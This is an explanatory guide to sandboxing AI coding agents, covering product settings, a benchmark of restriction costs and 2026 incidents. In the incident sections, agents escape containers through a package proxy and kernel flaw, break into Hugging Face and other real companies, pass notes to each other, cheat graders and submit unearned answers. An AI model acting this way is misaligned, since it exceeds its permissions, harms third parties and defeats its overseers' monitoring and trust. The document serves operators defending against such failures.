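Claude Code's equivalent is a permission mode called bypassPermissions. It leaves the sandbox on but removes much of its effect. According to Anthropic, a command that fails in the sandbox can run again outside it without a prompt in this mode. Sandboxed commands can also connect to any website that the operator hasn't specifically denied. To keep the boundary in this mode, an operator has to disable the retry and use the strict domain list.

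The retry is a form of escalation, which is a request to run an action outside the sandbox. Claude Code asks the user in manual mode, leaves the decision to the classifier in auto mode, and refuses every retry in dontAsk mode.

An allow-rule can remove the prompt before Claude Code retries a command outside the sandbox. Suppose the accountant works in manual mode and once told Claude Code to allow any Python command. If the invoice script fails because the sandbox blocks access to a file, Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox. The old rule approves the retry, and the script then runs with the accountant's full access. The accountant can add a rule that takes precedence over the old one and makes Claude Code ask before every such retry.

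Codex has rules that let commands beginning with certain words run outside its sandbox. OpenAI says such a rule is often better than broadly expanding what Codex can do, which is right if the command is narrow. In OpenClaw, an operator can mark a tool as "elevated" so that it runs outside the sandbox even when sandboxing is on.

Most exceptions to a sandbox probably begin with a program that doesn't work inside it. On macOS, several command-line tools, including GitHub's, can fail to verify encrypted connections inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Git can't use SSH there, even to reach a permitted server. Anthropic's suggested fixes include exempting the affected commands from the sandbox.

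When Claude chains several commands together, Claude Code runs the chain outside the sandbox only if every command matches the exemption list. An exemption for Docker therefore doesn't let a package installer on the same line run outside the sandbox.

Some exceptions are much broader than they look. For example, a Mac user can let a sandboxed command open a browser window by allowing Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control each other. The command can then also launch other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt.

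### When the sandbox cannot start

Turning on the sandbox in Claude Code doesn't guarantee that commands run inside it. The Linux version needs two extra packages, and native Windows isn't supported. If a package is missing or the system is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. The failIfUnavailable setting makes it exit instead.

Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, which should fail. Claude has to run the command itself, because a command that the user types into Claude Code's own shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox and would succeed whether or not the sandbox works.

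Anthropic's standalone runtime is safer when its settings file is damaged or missing. If the file is damaged, the runtime does not start. If the file is missing, it starts with no network access and very few writable folders, which leaves the agent with too little access rather than too much. Operators therefore can't assume from a normal start that their settings have loaded.

OpenClaw's setup script may switch sandboxing off if it can't finish preparing the sandbox. This behaviour is described in an undated copy of OpenClaw's Docker instructions included in openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw. The current script may differ, so an operator should check the setting after installation.

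Failing closed makes a product less reliable, which helps explain why some products don't do it. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, and any fault during startup made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the virtual machine but left code execution inside, so the agent can now help the user diagnose a fault while the virtual machine is down.

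Anthropic thinks that change weakens security only minimally, because the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to communicate with programs on the host. This second change matters more for an operator who installs tool servers written by strangers, because the virtual machine no longer limits what those servers can reach.

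### What an organisation can lock

An administrator can take many of these choices away from employees. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that centrally managed settings override the user's and the project's, apart from a few cases where a stricter local value still counts. To require Claude Code's sandbox, an administrator sets three values:

- The sandbox is on.
- Claude Code exits if the sandbox can't start.
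- Claude can't retry a blocked command outside the sandbox.

The third value also makes recent versions of Claude Code ignore any settings in a code repository that would loosen the sandbox, such as a list of exempt commands. Otherwise, a project downloaded from a stranger could include its own exemptions. Employees can still exempt commands in their personal settings, and can still type commands that run outside the sandbox.

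These values also stop Claude Code from starting on native Windows. A company with Windows machines can either apply them only to its Macs and Linux computers or move its Windows users to a container or Windows Subsystem for Linux.

The accountant can put the same three values in their personal settings file. Since version 2.1.285, the ban on retries in that file has applied even if a project's settings allow them. In earlier versions, the project's settings took precedence. Setting the ban in a personal file doesn't by itself make Claude Code ignore a project's other exceptions, so the accountant should still read the settings of any project they download.

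Codex uses a list of permitted sandbox modes. In OpenAI's example, employees can choose read-only or workspace access, but not full access. Administrators can set different requirements for different groups of users, but if an employee is in two groups, Codex applies only the requirements for the first matching group. If those requirements don't include a sandbox mode setting, Codex doesn't take one from the second group's requirements.

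Older settings can also override newer ones. In Codex, an operator can write a permission profile that combines file and network rules, but OpenAI warns that Codex ignores the chosen default profile if any configuration file it loads still contains the older sandbox setting. A managed list of permitted profiles prevents this, but only in version 0.138.0 and later. Companies running a mix of versions can keep the older restriction until everyone has updated.

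In Cowork, administrators can limit which folders users share with the virtual machine. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option would stop a faulty cleanup step from deleting the accountant's invoices, though a program could still overwrite them.

A company that wants employees to run Claude Code only in a container has to block other installations with device-management software, because Claude Code can't enforce that rule itself. Stronger isolation can also hide activity from the company's security staff. Their laptop-monitoring software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic lets staff collect event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

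### The 84% reduction in permission prompts

A sandbox can make an agent more convenient to use, because commands inside it no longer need individual approval. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal usage.

The figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the product and didn't publish the number of users, the kinds of task or the method of comparison. Its staff may also use the agent differently from other people. A large reduction is still plausible, because the sandbox's automatic mode is designed to approve commands that would otherwise cause a prompt.

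Anthropic wrote that sandboxing "safely" reduces permission prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the sandbox stopped or whether people paid more attention to the remaining prompts. Fewer prompts may not make people much more attentive, since most testers in Anthropic's later study approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

The comparison also predates auto mode. Many Claude Code users now see few prompts with or without a sandbox, so turning one on would probably save them fewer interruptions than it saved Anthropic's staff in 2025. For these users, the main reason to turn it on is that it limits what commands can reach.

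### Measuring what a strict policy costs

Restrictions can also make an agent worse at its job. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Permission Denied* using Boundary-Bench, a tool they released in August 2026 that adds security restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing test of coding agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, such as building a program from source or repairing a damaged repository.

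They tested 12 models, each paired with one harness, and ran every task three times under each of three policies:

1. **Control.** The agent has administrator rights, can write to any file and can connect to any website.
2. **Non-root.** The agent runs as an ordinary user, with no other restriction on files or websites.
3. **NIST-derived high.** The agent can reach 205 permitted domains and can write only to its working, temporary and settings folders. It also has no way to gain administrator rights. The name refers to a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST.

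The operating system enforced the limits on every process the agent started. Automatic checks tested the restrictions before each run, which began only if every check passed. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they discovered it through ordinary error messages.

Compared with the control, the strictest policy lowered the success rate of all 12 pairs by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised their cost by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows the pairs with the smallest and largest changes.

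| Model and harness | Change in success rate | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code | −18.3 points | +21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | −18.0 points | +16.0% |

Grok's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose sharply. Luna failed much more often, with only a small rise in cost. Cost per solved task combines both effects. It nearly tripled for Grok, from about $0.63 to $1.85, and rose by about half for Luna, from $0.21 to $0.32. Luna would still be much cheaper per solved task, but it would leave more work unfinished.

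Small differences between the pairs mean little because there were only three runs per task and no confidence intervals for these changes. All the researchers work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the study. They measured only the policy's drawbacks and didn't test whether it would stop an attack.

### Tasks the policy ruled out

Some of the measured loss was unavoidable. Davidovich and colleagues replayed Terminal-Bench's own solutions under the strictest policy, and 50 of the 89 still worked. They wrote new solutions that obeyed the policy for another 32 tasks, showing that 82 remained solvable.

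The policy ruled out the other seven tasks. Six required the agent to write somewhere the policy made read-only, for example to install a program in a system folder. The seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which wasn't on the list of permitted domains. Without these seven tasks, the drop in success rate ranged from 2.4 points for Grok to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5.

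The automatic graders also rejected some valid work. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite. Under the strictest policy, they built it in the permitted folder, but the grader checked only the usual system locations and failed every attempt. After the researchers corrected the grader, 80.6% of attempts passed. The headline figures use the original graders, so they slightly overstate the loss.

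### How the agents failed

The next table shows how runs ended on the 82 solvable tasks, averaged over all 12 pairs. A timeout is a failed run that used at least 95% of the time allowed. An early stop is a failed run that was among the shortest for its task. The researchers counted every other failure as a wrong solution.

| Policy | Success | Wrong solution | Timeout | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
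| Control | 72.5% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest policy | 65.1% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them, and instead kept trying until time ran out or submitted a solution that didn't work. The four pairs that used a harness called Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while Codex's extra failures were almost all wrong solutions. An operator who tightens a policy may therefore need to allow more time, and should check finished work more carefully.

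The researchers looked more closely at two tasks, running Luna 100 times on each under the control and the strictest policy. When the task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler, Luna's success rate stayed at about 84% under the strictest policy, but the median cost was 2.9 times that of the control. On a task involving Caffe, a machine-learning program, the success rate fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. Nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source because the agent couldn't install them normally.

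A workaround can also work for the agent but for no one else. In a statistics task, agents couldn't reach the usual source of R packages. Many tried one mirror site after another until they found the package they needed in a permitted Ubuntu repository. Almost all of them then calculated the right averages, but each had installed the package where only its own script could find it, so every run failed when the grader opened a fresh R session.

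A blocked agent may submit an answer it has no basis for. The Hugging Face task was to find the number of tokens in a dataset. In one run under the strictest policy, the agent never obtained the data but submitted exactly the right number, perhaps because the model had seen it in training. The grader accepted it. If the number had been wrong, a user might not have noticed that the agent had skipped the work.

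### Why no single restriction can take the blame

On the solvable tasks, success fell by 5.6 points when the agents lost administrator rights and by only another 1.8 under the strictest policy. That last step added file and network limits and also tightened the limits on privileges, so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that administrator rights matter most or that file and network limits barely reduce success.

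The restrictions also overlap. An agent that installs software for the whole machine needs both administrator rights and a writable system folder, so either restriction alone would block it. The first one the researchers add is therefore counted as the cause of the failure, and the second appears to have no effect. Of the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, 26 had original solutions that broke on both the file and privilege limits. Eleven of those also broke on the network limit, and the other six broke on the network limit alone.

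Counting blocked actions doesn't show which restrictions hinder agents most either. Among runs with complete records under the strictest policy, about 90% of blocked actions were network connections. But agents tended to repeat these, averaging 10.5 refusals per run that had any, compared with 1.4 for privilege requests. Blocking one compiler installation could also hinder an agent more than blocking ten downloads.

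To separate the effects, researchers would have to test every combination of the three restrictions, which means eight policies instead of three and 25,632 runs instead of 9,612. The answer might still depend on the harness, because Davidovich and colleagues tested each model with its usual one in the main comparison. When they swapped the harnesses of Grok and Luna, both models solved fewer tasks under every policy.

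### What an operator can expect

The control policy is a permissive baseline. Many people don't run agents with administrator rights, so the non-root results are a closer baseline for them. On the solvable tasks, moving from non-root to the strictest policy lowered success by 1.8 points on average, though the agents also had to spend more.

The strictest policy in the experiment is looser than some product defaults. Its list of domains is adapted from the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions, and it let agents read files anywhere. Local Codex allows no network access until someone approves it, so an unattended agent could lose more than the agents in the experiment did. But Claude Code tells the model which website it blocked, while the agents in the experiment got only a bare error. Agents might therefore waste less effort in a product that explains its refusals.

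Much of the effect of a stricter policy can be predicted before an agent runs by checking whether existing solutions still work under it. On the 50 tasks whose original solutions still worked, the success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the 32 that needed new solutions, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times its original level. An operator can run the same check with a script known to work. If it fails under the proposed policy, the operator can provide the missing package or permit one more folder before giving the job to an agent.

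The accountant's invoice script installs nothing during a run, writes to known places and uses one website. So if it works once under its strict rule, later runs should take about as much time and effort as they would without a sandbox.

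## How boundaries have failed

A boundary that works on one run can fail on a later one, and the right fix depends on which part failed. The table shows what each kind of failure might look like for the invoice skill.

| Part that failed | Example |
|---|---|
| A setting | An old web-fetching permission leaves a second website on the allow-list |
| The enforcing software | A bug in the laptop's kernel lets the script write to a read-only folder |
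| A permitted service | Someone breaks into the exchange-rate website and collects what the script sends |
| Something left outside the boundary | The agent runs a command from a downloaded folder before the sandbox starts |

The best-documented failures come from AI companies' own tests in 2026. In the most serious one, agents escaped through a permitted service.

### The package service at OpenAI

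In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents in containers. According to OpenAI's first disclosure (2026), the containers' network access was meant only for installing packages through an internally hosted proxy. The proxy software, Artifactory, had its own internet access to fetch those packages.

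On July 8, agents began reaching the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI's August technical report describes how one agent did so on July 9. The agent had gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then exploited Artifactory, which made the connection on its behalf. The controls stopped direct connections but didn't limit what the permitted service would do.

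The agents were looking for answers to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might store them. They found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and used them, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 production workers, which process datasets, and gained administrator rights on at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 17,600 actions were recovered, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

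Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and said the company's published packages were clean. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection on July 20.

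The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

### Two months of warnings

Agents in OpenAI's training runs had been leaving notes for each other in Artifactory since May, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not know how significant this was. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

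On July 4, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI then found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, blocked the flaw the agents had used, removed a login that many containers shared, and resumed testing on July 7. Agents got out again on July 8 through a different flaw.

After the early July repair, untrusted code could still use a service that could reach the internet. After July 20, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment and required every workload there to run in a microVM. It has since barred high-risk code from reaching the internet even indirectly, except through a cached service that some jobs need. Network controls now surround the whole cluster, in addition to the controls on each sandbox.

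### Internet access left on at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

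All four incidents happened in tests built by an outside evaluation company, which Anthropic identifies as Irregular in its account of the first three. The models had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but the models could get online without defeating any barrier. Anthropic attributes this mismatch in the first three incidents to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

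| Model | What it did | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data; all four runs continued after the model recognised the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems |
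| An internal research model | Broke into one company's internet-facing application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no more severe than the others |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. It still believes none would have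 happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The later discovery of the January incident supports this criticism, because the incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months and Anthropic's first search had missed it.

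Models can also escape misconfigured sandboxes when escaping is the task they are given. In March 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark on which leading models reliably escaped containers with common misconfigurations. Success on its easier levels does not show that models can escape a well-configured container.

### How these tests differ from ordinary use

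OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most a model could do. The prompts also told the models to attack something. Some of OpenAI's agents could reason for far longer than its products allow, and many had tasks that may be impossible. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes.

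Product safeguards would probably have made a large difference. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with Codex's harness and instructions, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level, a result OpenAI calls preliminary. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

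Operators therefore can't use these incidents to estimate how often an ordinary agent will attack its sandbox. The weaknesses in the boundaries still apply elsewhere, since many companies use containers and package proxies. A malicious skill or a prompt injection can also give an agent the harmful instruction that an ordinary user never would.

An agent may also try to get past its restrictions during a task that doesn't involve hacking. In May, an agent in an OpenAI training run was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open the linked files because it had no internet access. It tried to get them by breaking through Artifactory, but failed. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models escape a sandbox "helpfully" to finish a task.

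An agent may be less likely to look for a way around a restriction if it has an acceptable way to stop. The accountant could tell the agent that if the exchange-rate website is down, it should report the problem and leave the spreadsheet unfinished. The boundary still has to hold if the agent ignores that instruction.

### Flaws in the enforcing software

On July 19, agents at OpenAI used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container that ran Artifactory, then gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

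Network filters can have flaws too. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's filter in October 2026 that could let code send data past the allow-list. At the time, there was no patch and there were no known attacks.

Anthropic says that the widely used components in its products, gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors, have been dependable, and that the piece that failed was its custom allow-list proxy for Cowork, in the file-upload case described earlier. The new proxy checks the session's token and also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere, which could have opened another indirect route.

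This is one company's experience, but the pattern is likely to hold elsewhere, because many outsiders have attacked and repaired gVisor over the years, while a new proxy may have had only a few reviewers. Operators should therefore spend more time testing a custom component than testing the established sandbox around it.

### Code that ran before the trust prompt

The first time a user opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had answered. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a hook, which Claude Code loaded and ran at startup. A sandbox around shell commands wouldn't have helped, because hooks run outside it.

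Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the prompt before reading or running the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

Another weak point outside Claude Code's sandbox is the program that decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that an injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead this program to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so it had no such program to grant exceptions.

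### Nested boundaries

If one boundary can fail, an operator can put another around it. Suppose that code gets through the inner boundary with probability *p*₁ and the outer one with probability *p*₂. If the two fail independently, the probability that it gets through both is:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂

If code has a one in a thousand chance of getting past each of two boundaries, and the failures are independent, its chance of getting past both is one in a million. But suppose both boundaries allow the same package service, and code can take over that service with probability *q*. Then the probability *P* of getting past both is at least *q*, however strong the boundaries are otherwise. If *q* is also one in a thousand, the second boundary adds almost nothing against this route.

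One of OpenAI's agents had broken out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine, but the network controls still blocked its direct connection. Those controls made an exception for Artifactory. An operator adding a second boundary should therefore compare both boundaries' exceptions and remove any they share, or at least restrict what the shared service can reach.

Nesting different isolation technologies can help contain code when one of them fails. A single kernel flaw could let code escape two nested containers, but code that used the flaw to escape a container inside a microVM would still be inside the microVM.

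### Checks before a run

Someone could easily have found the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests by trying to reach a public website from inside the environment before starting. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside evaluators to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.

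The accountant can do something similar with a short test script that runs under the invoice skill's rule. The script should fail to do three things:

- Open a harmless file in another client's folder
- Write to the invoice folder
- Connect to an unlisted website

It should then succeed in fetching the exchange rates and writing to the permitted spreadsheet. These last checks matter because a script that can't run at all would also fail at the other three. The accountant should repeat the test after any update to the agent or its settings.

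A simple connection test would not have exposed the problem at OpenAI, because the containers couldn't connect directly. Finding it would have required testing what Artifactory could do for them. Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox that would contain a successful escape. The test can reveal unknown flaws, but a more capable model might later find others.

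Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution, which would have removed one of the main pressures on OpenAI's agents. Anthropic now tells evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no connection. If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

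### Monitoring at the edge

Monitoring can limit the damage when a boundary fails, but only if someone acts on the alerts. OpenAI had warnings in June and early July, but testing continued or soon resumed. Its staff must now pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved how well the monitor detects this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

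Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on its past incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A rule that raises an alarm at any connection to an unlisted address doesn't depend on the model's explanation, and it would have worked well in Anthropic's tests, where no internet traffic was expected. At OpenAI, the rule would have had to cover Artifactory's outgoing traffic, because the containers' own connections went to a permitted service.

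A monitor that only reports afterwards leaves time for damage. OpenAI's agents went from one process at Hugging Face to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it already knew about those cases.

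### Patching

Fast patching would have helped most against the kernel flaw at OpenAI, because the flaw was already public when the agents used it. Operators can reduce this risk by promptly updating both the host and the sandbox engine. The comparison of sandbox products described earlier shows how long some products leave old engines in place.

Patching could not have prevented the first use of Artifactory's unknown flaws. OpenAI reported one to the developer, JFrog, on July 6, and blocked it in its own installation, but two days later the agents were using another. When code has taken over a service, an operator should assume that more flaws remain and disconnect the service from untrusted code until someone has investigated. Disconnecting it also stops legitimate package installation, so operators need another way to supply essential software, such as a fixed set of packages prepared before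 the run.

### Runs in which the boundary held

These cases can't show how often boundaries fail, because nobody publishes a count of all sandboxed runs, let alone of those in which code could have crossed the boundary. The count of failures is also incomplete, since companies report only some of them, usually the serious ones.

Anthropic's first review comes closest to measuring how often sandboxes fail. It found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That ratio isn't a sandbox failure rate, because the review covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, not a sample of sealed environments, and counted break-ins at other organisations rather than every boundary crossing. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases of similar severity. Dividing by this larger total would make sandboxes look safer than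 the evidence supports, because it includes many runs that posed little challenge to a boundary.

In deliberate tests, testers can count the runs in which nothing went wrong. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) describes a November 2026 report in which Anthropic tried more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandbox environments. By this account, newer Claude models without the usual product safeguards reached outside their sandboxes in 21–32% of cases and misused what they found in 0.6–1.6%. The figures are second-hand, and the article credits Anthropic's own testers with finding the Cowork upload flaw, but Anthropic says an outside party reported it. Even if the figures are accurate, they depend on the scenarios the testers chose, and an operator can't apply them to a different sandbox or an ordinary job.
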